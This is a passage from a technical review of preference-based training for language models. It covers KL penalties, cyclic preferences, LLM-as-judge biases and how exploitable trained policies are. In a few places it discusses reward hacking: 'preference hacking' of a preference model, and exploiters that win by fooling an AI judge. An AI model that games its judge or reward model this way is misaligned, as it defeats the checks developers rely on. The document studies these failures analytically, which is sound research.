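A large enough KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference. If training moves 10% of the probability from some responses to others, no opponent's win rate against the model can rise by more than 10 points. A strong penalty therefore leaves the model about as exploitable as the reference, so the model will be fairly safe only if the reference was already hard to exploit.

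Using the minimax policy as the reference would make the penalty more dependable. Against the opponent with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, exploitability would start at zero and rise as the penalty weakened. At τ = 0.2, the trained policy would win 57.1% of the time and have an exploitability of 3.7 points. At τ = 0.1, those figures would be 62.3% and 7.0 points. The constrained solution does about 2 points better in each case. A developer who can compute the minimax policy can usually solve the constrained problem too, so they would have little reason to use the penalty.

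### Setting a limit without an exact solution

For real prompts, nobody can compute an exact minimax policy over all possible responses. Poker researchers have the same difficulty, and some measure safety relative to a strategy the player already has. Jeary and Turrini use that strategy's worst-case payoff in place of the value of the game. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also starts from an existing strategy with a known guarantee, and allows every later strategy to fall below that guarantee by at most a chosen budget. The language-model equivalent would be to let a new model's worst-case win rate fall at most a few points below the current model's. This limit would prevent large drops, but if the current model's worst case is poor, the new model's could be poor too.

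Someone still has to check that a policy meets the limit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) does this by computing an exact best response to each proposed strategy in the original game before using the strategy. This works only for games small enough to solve exactly. For a language model, a search for strong opponents gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it can't confirm that a policy stays within the developer's 5-point limit.

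## How often real preferences run in cycles

The case for minimax policies and compromises depends partly on how common and how strong cycles are. Researchers have looked for them in the choices of individual judges, the majority preferences of many judges, and the average win rates of whole models.

Results for individual judges or single prompts do not carry over to majority votes or averages. Judges who each have a firm ranking can still produce a cycle by majority vote, and averaging over many prompts can hide cycles. For example, if three models beat one another in a circle on one prompt, and the circle reverses with the same margins on the next, their average win rates against one another are all 50%.

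### One person's choices

The best-known evidence that individuals make cyclic choices comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gamble gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later one added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had almost the same odds, so some students chose the earlier one for its larger prize. But the same students chose the last gamble over the first, where the difference in odds was easy to see, so their choices formed a cycle.

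Tversky chose 8 of 18 students for the main experiment because their choices in an earlier session already leaned toward cycles. The experiment therefore shows that cycles can occur, but not how common they are. The students also faced each pair of gambles only 20 times, and someone with no preference would pick one or the other at least 12 times out of 20 about half the time. Iverson and Falmagne allowed for this chance variation in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students.

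Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies. They pointed out that a person's ranking may change from one occasion to the next. Someone who switches evenly between the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox will make each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time, without ever holding a cyclic preference. The researchers found that data from many of the studies were consistent with transitive rankings that vary in this way.

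This defends the rationality of the people in the studies, but the preference matrix still contains a cycle. A response that loses two-thirds of its comparisons with another is equally exploitable whether the judges have cyclic preferences or keep changing their rankings. Sampling error is the more important objection for preference learning, because cycles caused by it shrink or disappear with more data.

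*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tversky's experiment as evidence that human preferences are often cyclic. The experiment is weak evidence for "often", given how Tversky selected the students and what the reanalyses found.

### Majorities over many responses

Liu and colleagues argue that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, each of m labelers independently draws a ranking of n responses. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and a labeler fills the ranking from the top, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight.

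With three labelers, three responses and equally likely rankings, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. But every added response creates new groups of three that might form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three labelers, and weights that stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n), where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n.

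The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. With n responses and m labelers, it shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the probability. For an even number of labelers it is 1/n. The probability still goes to zero if a small enough minority of the labelers rank the responses in some other way.

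These results hold the number of labelers fixed while the responses multiply. If the number of responses stays fixed and the panel grows instead, the cycles lose their importance. With equally likely rankings, a majority cycle remains possible however large the panel is, but every preference probability approaches 50%, so an opponent gains almost nothing by exploiting the cycle. Under the Luce model, a labeler ranks y above y′ with probability

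λ(y) / [λ(y) + λ(y′)],

where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score, so the preferences of the whole population contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem therefore come from chance differences between a panel and the population it is drawn from. A developer who asked three people would see 2-to-1 majorities running in a circle, but a minimax policy computed from them would reflect the accidents of who was asked. The cycles are real only if those three people are the whole population that the developer cares about.

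Liu and colleagues also simulated large populations. They randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, treating every split of opinion as equally likely. About 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

Preferences over real responses seem more orderly than random rankings. If three labelers ranked 64 responses at random, a Condorcet winner would exist only about a third of the time. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, at least 73.8% of the samples of 64 responses had one.

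*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences over AI-generated graphics, allows a more direct test. Random rankings would have produced majority cycles in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was at or below that on all nine criteria the designers judged, and significantly below it on four. Factions with opposing rankings would have pushed the rate above 21.1%, so *TASTE* attributes the pattern to a weak shared ordering with individual noise. If that is right, a larger panel would find fewer cycles. But with only 80 cases per criterion, the rates on the other five criteria are statistically indistinguishable from random.

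CoVal, the OpenAI dataset that Holliday and colleagues used, would allow a similar test for text. Its annotators disagree widely. In 1,320 of the 1,399 sets, every possible division of the four responses into a better and a worse group contradicts at least one annotator. But one dissenter is enough to contradict a division, so this figure is weak evidence of how often majorities form a cycle. Each set has only about 17 annotators, so even a careful count would include many accidental cycles and would need a comparison with random rankings like the one in *TASTE*. Chen and colleagues' 118 cyclic matrices from human ratings show that majority cycles occur in human data, but not how often.

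### AI judges

Many developers now use language models as judges, and a single AI judge can supply all the preferences for a training run. Its choices are then used in place of the population's.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two language models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared 20 models' responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed opponent. A judge's preference between two responses was its probability of choosing one over the other, averaged over both orders of presentation. The table shows how often each judge's preferences among three models' responses to the same instruction were intransitive.

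| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, middling and weak | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One strong, two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, one weak | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that decided every comparison among three models by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to that rate even when the models differ clearly in quality. GPT-4-Turbo produces far fewer cycles, and they occur mostly among models of similar quality.

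This suggests that stronger judges are less intransitive, but it compares only two judges, both from 2023. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) found cycles in up to 6.7% of samples even with state-of-the-art judges, and found that more accurate judges are sometimes less consistent. It attributes most cycles to random error, but this conclusion depends on its noise model.

*Close and Sort* (2026) found the highest rate, with majority cycles in 1,249 of 3,600 sets of AI judgments (35%). These sets were matched for ability, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that cycles are most common among candidates of similar ability, so the rate is a poor guide to comparisons between good and bad responses.

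Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, and a few when it judged each pair once in a random order. The win rates still didn't exactly fit a single score per model. If they had, GPT-4-Turbo would have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, because its own responses tied with GPT-4o's and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It actually won 72% of the time. Small differences like this changed the rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models served as the fixed opponent. The choice of opponent can matter even when there is a clear order, as the earlier examples without cycles showed.

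Cycles between models are easy to find when the models are compared by measurements instead of judges. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared pairs of models by a majority of three measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. But it searched every group of three from six measures, and counted a subject as cyclic if it found even one cycle. The result shows that trade-offs between criteria can easily produce cycles, but it doesn't show that judges who weigh the criteria together have cyclic preferences.

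### How position bias and ties create false cycles

Many AI judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose three responses are equally good and a judge always picks the one that comes first. If the prompts list A before B, B before C and C before A, the judge's choices form a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the cycle, because each response then has a 50% win rate against each of the others.

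Xu and colleagues found that intransitivity rose with position bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the two responses reversed at least one of the three pairwise preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the preferences from both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. Averaging did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged preferences were often so close to 50% that small fluctuations could decide the winner.

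GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes intransitive even when presentation order did not affect any of its three preferences, so position bias is not the whole explanation. Asking the judge to reason before choosing reduced position bias but increased intransitivity. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, much as Tversky's students did.

Ties can also make a consistent judge look intransitive. Suppose a judge scores A at 3.0, B at 2.4 and C at 1.8, and declares a tie when two scores are less than one point apart. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C. A strict test counts this as a violation, because A and C should also tie. If a researcher breaks the two ties by tossing coins, then a quarter of the time C beats B and B beats A, which creates a cycle even though the judge's scores rank A first, B second and C third.

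Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, show that such ties can hide information about which response is better. They asked GPT-4o to score responses from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one is known to be better. In 17% of pairs, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses. When they averaged the nine possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each one, the better response had the higher average in 72% of those ties.

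They also had a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compare pairs, allowing ties. Combining the verdicts from the two orders gave an accuracy of 57%. Averaging the probabilities over both orders before picking a verdict raised this to 73%. Counting cycles from verdicts instead of probabilities discards this information, so the count is more likely to include false cycles. Xu and colleagues did use probabilities, and found that letting the judge declare ties increased both position bias and intransitivity.

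### Separating the cyclic part of a preference

Instead of counting cycles, one can ask how much of a preference matrix a single score per response leaves unexplained. Huang and colleagues divide the log-odds of each preference into two parts:

log-odds that y beats y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

The first part is an ordinary difference in scores. The second is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for each response over all its opponents.

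In the running example, this gives A a score of 0.33, B −0.18 and C −0.15. The cyclic part adds 0.88 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Alone, it would make each response beat the next 71% of the time, while the scores alone would make A beat each of B and C about 62% of the time and leave B and C almost level. The example is therefore mostly cyclic, with a mild overall advantage for A.

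Huang and colleagues trained a preference model with both parts and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. The 2-billion-parameter version was 57.6% accurate, 1.2 points above the best alternative. The 8-billion-parameter version was 71.0% accurate, 0.9 points above an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

These gains are small and may not come from cycles. Changing other details of the model's design moved accuracy by up to 1.1 points, and in some settings removing a component improved it. The supposedly cyclic part also did not average to zero in practice, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain some of the ordinary ranking. A more flexible model can predict better on a benchmark that rewards picking the best response even if the underlying preferences aren't cyclic.

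Tests on artificial cycles don't show how often real preferences are cyclic either. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a cyclic dataset from responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The dataset uses groups in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on the first. Such data can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons.

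### Why margins matter, and how to measure them

The number of cycles is a poor guide to exploitability. If a policy always gives the same response from a cycle of three, its exploitability is the margin over 50% by which another response in the cycle beats it, provided that no response outside the cycle does better against it. This margin is at least 10 points in the running example, but it would be one point for any of the three responses if every preference in the cycle were 51%. A developer could then ignore the cycle, because a minimax policy would improve the worst-case win rate by at most one point. The best response in the earlier example had an exploitability of 40 points, even though that example had no cycle.

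Xu and colleagues found that cycles are most common among similar models, which suggests that many cycles have small margins. It doesn't prove this, because two models with the same average quality can give very different answers to a particular prompt, and judges may strongly prefer one answer.

Small margins also take many judgments to detect. Distinguishing a preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 100 judgments if the true preference is 60%, 400 if it is 55% and 10,000 if it is 51%. With 17 annotators, as in a typical CoVal set, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 12 percentage points. Such a dataset can reveal strong cycles but can't distinguish moderate ones from chance.

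A study that aimed to settle the question could use many real prompts, with ten responses to each, written by the models a developer is training and their strongest rivals. It would collect about 400 independent judgments of every pair of responses, showing each response first in half of them. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so each prompt would need about 18,000 judgments. That would be expensive with people but feasible with AI judges, though the results would then apply only to the AI judges' preferences.

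The researchers would use half of the judgments to choose the least exploitable single response, the best response to a fixed opponent, and the strongest reply to each. They would use the other half to measure how often those replies win. Without this split, they would overstate exploitability, because part of the strongest reply's apparent success is luck. If the least exploitable single response usually lost to its strongest reply by only a point or two on the second half, randomizing would add little protection. If it often lost by ten points or more, cycles would be a practical problem. The margin by which the best response to a fixed opponent lost would show how risky it is to train against a fixed opponent, whether or not cycles are the cause.

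## How exploitable trained policies have proved to be

To test directly how risky it is to train against a fixed opponent, one can train a policy that way and then look for something that beats it. Counting cycles isn't enough, because a policy can be exploitable even when preferences have no cycles.

### Measuring exploitability

When the list of responses is short and the preference matrix is known, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly by checking the policy against each response. Chen and colleagues do this for small games in their work on self-play without a penalty.

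Nobody can compute a language model's exploitability exactly, because nobody can list every response that an opponent might give. Researchers can estimate it by playing the policy against a pool of existing models and recording its worst result, or by freezing the policy and training a new model, called an exploiter, to beat it. Both methods give only a lower bound, because the pool may not contain the strongest opponent and the exploiter's training may not find it.

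A pool of opponents can miss a weakness completely. Suppose a policy always answers A, and the pool is the three opponents used earlier. The policy wins 66%, 50% and 51% of the time against them, so its estimated exploitability is zero. Its true exploitability is 10 points, because C beats A.

*Reinforcement Learning* froze the highest-rated policy from each of several algorithms for a two-player game and trained an exploiter against each one. Every exploiter eventually won more than half the time. A policy from single-player training was easier to exploit than almost all the others. Single-player training resembles training against a fixed opponent because nothing adapts to the learner, but this evidence comes from one game.

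*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate exploiter for each position at the table. The exploiters did well against an early version of Solly, taken after 10,000 training steps. The paper's estimates of exploitability are lower bounds, because an ideal exploiter might find better strategies.

When the policies are language models, an exploiter might also win by fooling the judge. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained policies to search for pairs of responses on which a preference model may reverse the true preference. Without human answers during training, they used disagreement among several preference models as a sign of error. In tests with a simulated judge whose preferences they knew, the trained policies found more pairs with both high disagreement and reversed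 preferences than untrained policies did.

An exploiter trained against an AI judge could learn to find such errors by itself. Its win rate would then be a valid lower bound on exploitability under that judge's preferences, but not under human preferences. Testing the exploiter with a second judge, or with people, would show how much of its win rate holds up under their preferences.

### The summarization experiment

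The best-known evidence from language models comes from a 2023 test in which Munos and colleagues trained a pool of small models to summarize Reddit posts. All the policies began as copies of the same fine-tuned model. One trained as a best response to this starting model, another trained by self-play, and others trained against a blend of the starting model and their own current version. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy on a standard reward model.

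The game-based training used comparisons from a 3-billion-parameter preference model that agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged the finished policies on 2,000 samples per pairing, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points. The table shows how often the row's policy beat the column's.

| | Starting model | Best response | Blend, 3/4 starting model | Self-play | Reward-trained | Blend, 1/8 starting model |
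|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | 94.3% | 50% | 34.2% | 21.1% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| **Blend, 3/4 starting model** | 96.5% | 65.8% | 50% | 31.0% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| **Self-play** | 98.3% | 78.9% | 69.0% | 50% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| **Reward-trained** | 99.0% | 85.2% | 71.6% | 51.1% | 50% | 40.2% |
| **Blend, 1/8 starting model** | 98.2% | 83.7% | 76.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% | 50% |

The best-response policy lost to all 12 of the other trained policies. Its worst loss was to the reward-trained policy, and it implies an exploitability of at least 35 points under PaLM 2's preferences. The same calculation gives at least 9 points for self-play and at least 10 for the reward-trained policy. The policy in the bottom row beat every other policy, so its lower bound is zero, but it isn't necessarily a minimax policy, because a policy trained to exploit it might still have beaten it.

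### Why the result does not show a cycle

This policy beat the starting model less often than any of the 12 others did. A best response to the starting model would have beaten it at least as often as any other policy, so this policy was not one. Its results only resemble the rock-paper-scissors problem, in which a policy learns to beat one opponent and then loses to the rest.

In the running example, C beats A but does far worse than A against the opponent that mostly gives B. A policy that beats a genuine best response can't do better than that best response against the original opponent, and in a cycle it will usually do worse. In the summarization experiment, the policies that beat the best-response policy also did better than it against the starting model.

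Most of the result follows from giving each policy a single score. The reward-trained policy beat the starting model at odds of 99 to 1, and the best-response policy beat it at odds of about 16.5 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward-trained policy should therefore beat the best-response policy at odds of about 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. It won 85.2% of the time. For self-play, the predicted figure is 77.8% and the observed figure was 78.9%. The prediction is less accurate for the policy in the bottom row, at 76.7% against an observed 83.7%, but both figures are above 50%.

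The full set of results is also close to a ranking. The only cycles are among four policies whose win rates against each other were all within 1.2 points of 50%, which is less than the margin of error. Cycles among individual summaries could still exist, since averaging over posts can hide them, but the experiment gives no sign of them.

### What may have gone wrong in training

Munos and colleagues suggest that the best-response policy may have engaged in "preference hacking" by overfitting to the preference model's outputs on the starting model's summaries. (Their discussion describes the 94% as a result against self-play, but their table shows it was against the starting model.) If overfitting were the whole explanation, the policy should have scored well under the preference model used to train it.

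Training failed to find the best response to the starting model. The paper also reports results from that preference model with the KL penalties included, which is the score the best-response policy was trained to maximize against the starting model. The policy scored 93.3%, the lowest of all 13 trained policies, while the highest scored 98.6%. Neither the change of judge nor the KL penalty can explain this result, since the score uses the original preference model and already includes the penalty.

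The choice of judge did matter when self-play was compared with the reward-trained policy. Self-play scored 74.1% with the training judge but won only 48.9% of the time with PaLM 2 as the judge. Part of this difference may come from the penalties, which only the first figure includes. Still, results from the training judge alone could have made self-play look much better than it was.

The training settings are a more likely source of the problem. The researchers chose a single penalty weight, 0.008, from four candidates for all the game-based methods, and ran each method for 10,000 steps. They chose a separate weight of 0.05 for the reward-trained policy. They say they did not try to optimize each method's settings, and that they meant the experiment to show how their approach could work in practice, not to establish that one method is better.

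Shared settings may have been especially bad for the best-response policy because its opponent was so weak. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an improvement that raises the win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 62% raises the win rate against a weak one only from 95% to 97%. The policy therefore had much less to gain from improving, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model was the same. The other results fit this explanation. As the starting model's weight in the opponent's blend rose from a half to one, the win rate against the reward-trained policy fell from 50% to 15%.

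So the experiment varied both whether the opponent changed and how strong it was. A fixed but stronger opponent, such as a frozen copy of the self-play policy, might have produced a much better policy. The results are a good reason not to train against an opponent that the model already beats almost every time, but they are much weaker evidence about fixed opponents in general.

### A later test with a shared judge

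In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) ran another pool test with the language model Qwen2-1.5B. They trained one policy with IPO on responses from the starting model, so its opponent was fixed. They trained four others over many rounds, each on responses from its own latest version. The same preference model supplied the training data and judged the results.

The IPO policy lost to all four, which won between 58.8% and 68.8% of the time, so its exploitability under this judge was at least 18.8 points. But IPO had only one round of training on the full set of instructions, while the others had up to seven. The training pairs were also the best and worst of five sampled responses, whereas IPO's theory assumes random pairs. The paper doesn't give the IPO policy's win rate against the starting model, so the losses could again mean the policy was weaker overall.

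Results for two of the other policies come closer to showing that the opponent matters. One, trained with a strong penalty for deviating from a fixed reference policy, beat the starting model 77.0% of the time. The other, trained with the paper's own method, COMAL, which updates the reference policy during training, beat the starting model 74.5% of the time. But the COMAL policy won 55.2% of their direct comparisons, so a developer choosing by win rate against the starting model would have picked the policy that loses head to head.

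Both policies beat the starting model, so this isn't a cycle. Even the reversal may not be real, because a difference of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions could easily be chance.

### Games with a known answer

In a small game, researchers can compare a trained policy with the exact minimax policy. Swamy and colleagues created cyclic preferences over three options by combining three groups of judges, each with consistent preferences, in varying proportions. Their self-play method came very close to the minimax policy across these mixtures. A policy trained on a reward model typically learned to choose one option almost every time.

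Such a policy can be very exploitable. For example, if the three groups were equally large and held the rotated rankings of the Condorcet paradox, any single option would lose to another two-thirds of the time, so its exploitability would be 16.7 points. The reward model in this experiment kept learning from new comparisons throughout training. In theory, these frequent updates might have brought the policy to the minimax solution on average, but they did not do so here.

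In a second task, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to move across a plane. The judge divided the plane into wedges around a centre and preferred each wedge to the one behind it, all the way around the circle. Within a wedge, the judge preferred positions further from the centre. The exact minimax policy is too hard to compute, but by symmetry it should spread the robot's final positions evenly around the circle, away from the centre.

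During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles, so its behaviour matched this description on average. But a single version that usually finishes in one slice would lose to a policy that finishes in the next.

These tasks show that self-play can handle strongly cyclic preferences on which a reward model fails, but they did not involve language models or include a policy trained against a fixed opponent. *COMAL* presents a three-response game in which repeated rounds of DPO or IPO cycle around the equilibrium without converging to it.

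Chen and colleagues do report duality gaps, for random games with 10 or 100 responses. The gap of their unpenalized method kept shrinking in the smaller games, while penalized methods levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty. Three of the competing methods failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. All the methods were designed to find an equilibrium, so again none trained a policy against a fixed opponent. The researchers say they lacked the resources to repeat the experiment on a language model.

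### Choosing among sampled responses

The closest comparison between a best response and a minimax policy on real prompts involves no training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, from September 2026, samples 64 responses to a prompt from an ordinary language model. A preference model then compares every pair to fill in a 64-by-64 preference matrix. A standard solver finds the minimax policy for that matrix, and the system samples its answer from that policy.

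The study compares this with choosing the response that has the highest average win rate against the other 63. Since all the responses come from the same model, this choice estimates the best response to that model among the 64 samples. The two methods use the same responses and preference model, and differ only in whether they optimize against a fixed opponent or for the worst case.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another language model, compared the chosen responses with reference answers from three datasets. It judged each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts differed, the pair counted as a draw, worth half a win.

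| Dataset | Random response | Highest average win rate | Minimax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Both methods improved on a random response by far more than they differed from each other. With only 100 prompts per dataset, the largest difference between them amounts to about three extra wins. As noted earlier, the two methods had to choose the same response in 73.8% of the samples. If that share holds for each dataset, they could differ on only about 26 prompts in each.

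According to the study, this agreement comes from the data and doesn't make the minimax calculation redundant. On the remaining prompts, the response with the highest average may lose badly to another of the 64, and a comparison with reference answers would not reveal this. In the running example, always answering A and the minimax policy both win 50% of the time against the opponent with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, but always answering A has an exploitability of 10 points, while the minimax policy's is zero.

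The study never reports exploitability, although its matrices contain most of the data needed to calculate it. For each prompt, one could look up the highest win rate that any of the 64 responses has against the chosen one. With almost no extra work, this would show how much protection the minimax policy adds under the preference model. A second judge could then check whether the responses that appear to exploit the chosen one really do.

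### When the preference model is wrong

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* also proves that errors in the preference model put a floor under the duality gap of any selection method. Suppose a model gives K responses equally often, and the preference model's root-mean-square error over random pairs is ε. If ε is at most √2/(3K), then for any method there are preferences for which

DualGap ≥ ε · K / (2√2).

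The proof uses a preference model that is wrong about a single pair of responses. There are 64 responses, and the model estimates that response 1 beats each of the others 66.7% of the time and that the others all tie with each other. Every estimate is correct except the one for response 1 against response 2. The true figure for that pair is either 100% or 33.3%, and the model's estimates don't show which.

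If it is 100%, response 1 is the best choice, but if it is 33.3%, response 2 is. Always giving response 1 risks an exploitability of 16.7 points, and never giving it risks at least as much. The safest choice is to give response 1 half the time, which still leaves an exploitability of at least 8.3 points in the worse case. Yet the root-mean-square error over all pairs is only 0.7 points, because it averages one large mistake over thousands of correct entries.

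So a small average error does not guarantee low exploitability, whether a developer optimizes against a fixed opponent or for the worst case. The study proves a matching upper bound for its minimax method of three times ε multiplied by a measure of how well the original model covers the possible responses. That measure is at least the number of possible responses. In the example with 64 responses, the upper bound already exceeds the largest possible gap, and a real language model has vastly more responses. The theorem shows why errors are dangerous, but it can't be used to certify that a deployed model is safe from exploitation.

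### The missing experiment

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a related study of image generators, also doesn't measure exploitability. It defines the duality gap but reports only automatic quality scores and win rates against the original model. Its best results came from a penalty that kept the new policy close to both the original model and its own previous version. The five scoring models used for these results also chose the training pairs, and the trained policy was compared only with the original model, so the results can't show whether some other policy would beat it.

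None of these studies trains an exploiter against a language model that was optimized against a fixed opponent, or reports a duality gap for one. Such an experiment could start with one model and one judge, and train three policies: one against a fixed opponent, one by self-play and one by a compromise such as a restricted Nash response. Each method would need separate tuning. Researchers should also confirm that the first policy beats its fixed opponent at least as often as the other two do, because the best-response policy in the summarization experiment did not.

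They would then freeze all three policies and train several exploiters against each, with the same budget but different starting points. They would check whether the exploiters' wins carry over to new prompts and a second judge. They would also run the same procedure on a small game with a known answer to see how much exploitability it typically misses.

The exploiters' results against the original fixed opponent would help to explain any weakness. If an exploiter beats the policy and also beats the fixed opponent more often than the policy does, the policy was probably just undertrained. If the exploiter beats the policy but does clearly worse against the fixed opponent than the policy does, specializing against that opponent has made the policy exploitable.

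## Whether a model in use faces a worst-case opponent

Exploitability measures how a policy fares against its strongest opponent, which a model in use may never meet. Even an exact value wouldn't show whether anyone is worse off, because that depends on what the opponent represents in actual use. It could be an existing model, a rival that adapts, a better answer that nobody gave, or a second answer written after the first.

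### A known incumbent or benchmark

A developer deciding whether to replace its current model faces an opponent that will not react, as does anyone whose model is ranked against one stored set of answers. Huang and colleagues describe IPO as training a policy to outperform a fixed competitor. Here the developer wants a best response to the current model. If that model gives A, B and C with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, always answering A wins 66% of the time. That figure already includes the comparisons with C, which beats A.

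This argument is weaker for a benchmark than for an incumbent. Developers usually use a benchmark to estimate what users will think, but users never see the benchmark's answers. When preferences are cyclic, beating those answers does not show that users would prefer the model to their real alternatives.

### Rivals that adapt

A developer whose model is exploitable can lose customers if competitors can study the released model and build one to beat it. *Dueling Algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) analyses this kind of competition. In its main example, a user with one web page in mind enters the same query in two search engines and chooses the engine that ranks the page higher. The engines' designers know only how likely users are to want each page.

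Without competition, the best ranking lists pages in order of popularity, which puts the wanted page as high as possible on average. A rival can beat this ranking by moving the most popular page to the bottom and every other page up one place. The rival then wins unless the user wants the most popular page. With n almost equally popular pages, the rival wins with probability about 1 − 1/n.

*Price of Competition and Dueling Games* (Dehghani, HajiAghayi and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which 35% of users want page 1, 33% want page 2 and 32% want page 3. The order 2, 3, 1 beats 1, 2, 3 for 65% of users, 3, 1, 2 beats 2, 3, 1 for 67%, and 1, 2, 3 beats 3, 1, 2 for 68%. The orders therefore form a cycle even though each user's preferences are consistent.

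The order 2, 3, 1 is also slightly worse for users on average than the order it beats. It moves the wanted page up one place for 65% of users and down two places for the other 35%, so the page's average position worsens from 1.97 to 2.02. The win rate doesn't reflect this because it measures only how many people prefer a response, not how much they gain or lose.

Immorlica and colleagues also studied other standard algorithms. The table shows how often a rival wins in its best case, counting ties as half a win.

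| Task | Standard solution | Rival's highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking n pages | Order of popularity | 1 − 1/n |
| Racing through a network | Route with the shortest expected time | 100% |
| Hiring | Pass over the first 37% of candidates, then hire the next one who beats all before them | 51% to 82% |
| Compressing data | Huffman coding | 67% to 75% |
| Searching a sorted list | Binary search | About 62.5% |

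In each of these games, some randomized strategy wins at least half the time against any rival. Adaptive rivals are therefore the best argument for a minimax policy, but such a policy protects the developer's market share and may not serve users well. Dehghani and colleagues compared the worst minimax ranking with the best possible ranking for users. If a page's value to the user falls steadily with its position, and there are at least ten pages, the minimax ranking keeps at least 61.2% of the best possible value. For binary search and compression, there is no such guaranteed minimum if value can depend on position in any way.

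The developer's own gain depends on how quickly rivals react. Suppose the developer faces the expected opponent for a fraction p of the time until its next release, and the strongest possible rival after that. The calculation is then the same as for a restricted Nash response. Against the opponent above, always answering A is best if p is over 0.625. Against the opponent with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, always answering B is best only if p is over 0.83, because B loses so heavily to A.

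Real markets may not fit a two-player game. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which platforms choose generative models from a shared pool and users go to whichever platform suits them best. In one example, two platforms serve two equal-sized groups of users. The platforms earn 0.45 and 0.40 if they choose different models, but about 0.41 each if both choose the second model. The total payoff is not constant, so one platform's gain need not be the other's loss, and guarding against the most damaging rival may not be the best strategy.

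Wei and colleagues also show that competition can leave users worse off. When a third model joins the pool in their example, both platforms switch to it, and the average quality users receive falls from 0.85 to 0.84. In other cases the market never settles, because each platform's best response gives another platform a reason to switch.

### No rival, but a better answer

Many people see only one answer, but exploitability might still matter to them as a measure of what they missed. For example, if a model always gives A, 60% of judges would have preferred C.

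This is a serious complaint when the developer could have avoided it. In the earlier example without a cycle, a model trained against the weakest response learns to give response 2, although 90% of judges prefer response 1. Response 1 beats both of the others, so nobody could make this complaint about it.

In a cycle, the complaint that most judges prefer another response applies to every response. Here, 60% of judges prefer C to A, 80% prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C. It is hard to blame a developer for a defect that every choice has, so one can only object to a response that loses by more than necessary. This favours A, the least exploitable of the three, because its worst loss is the smallest.

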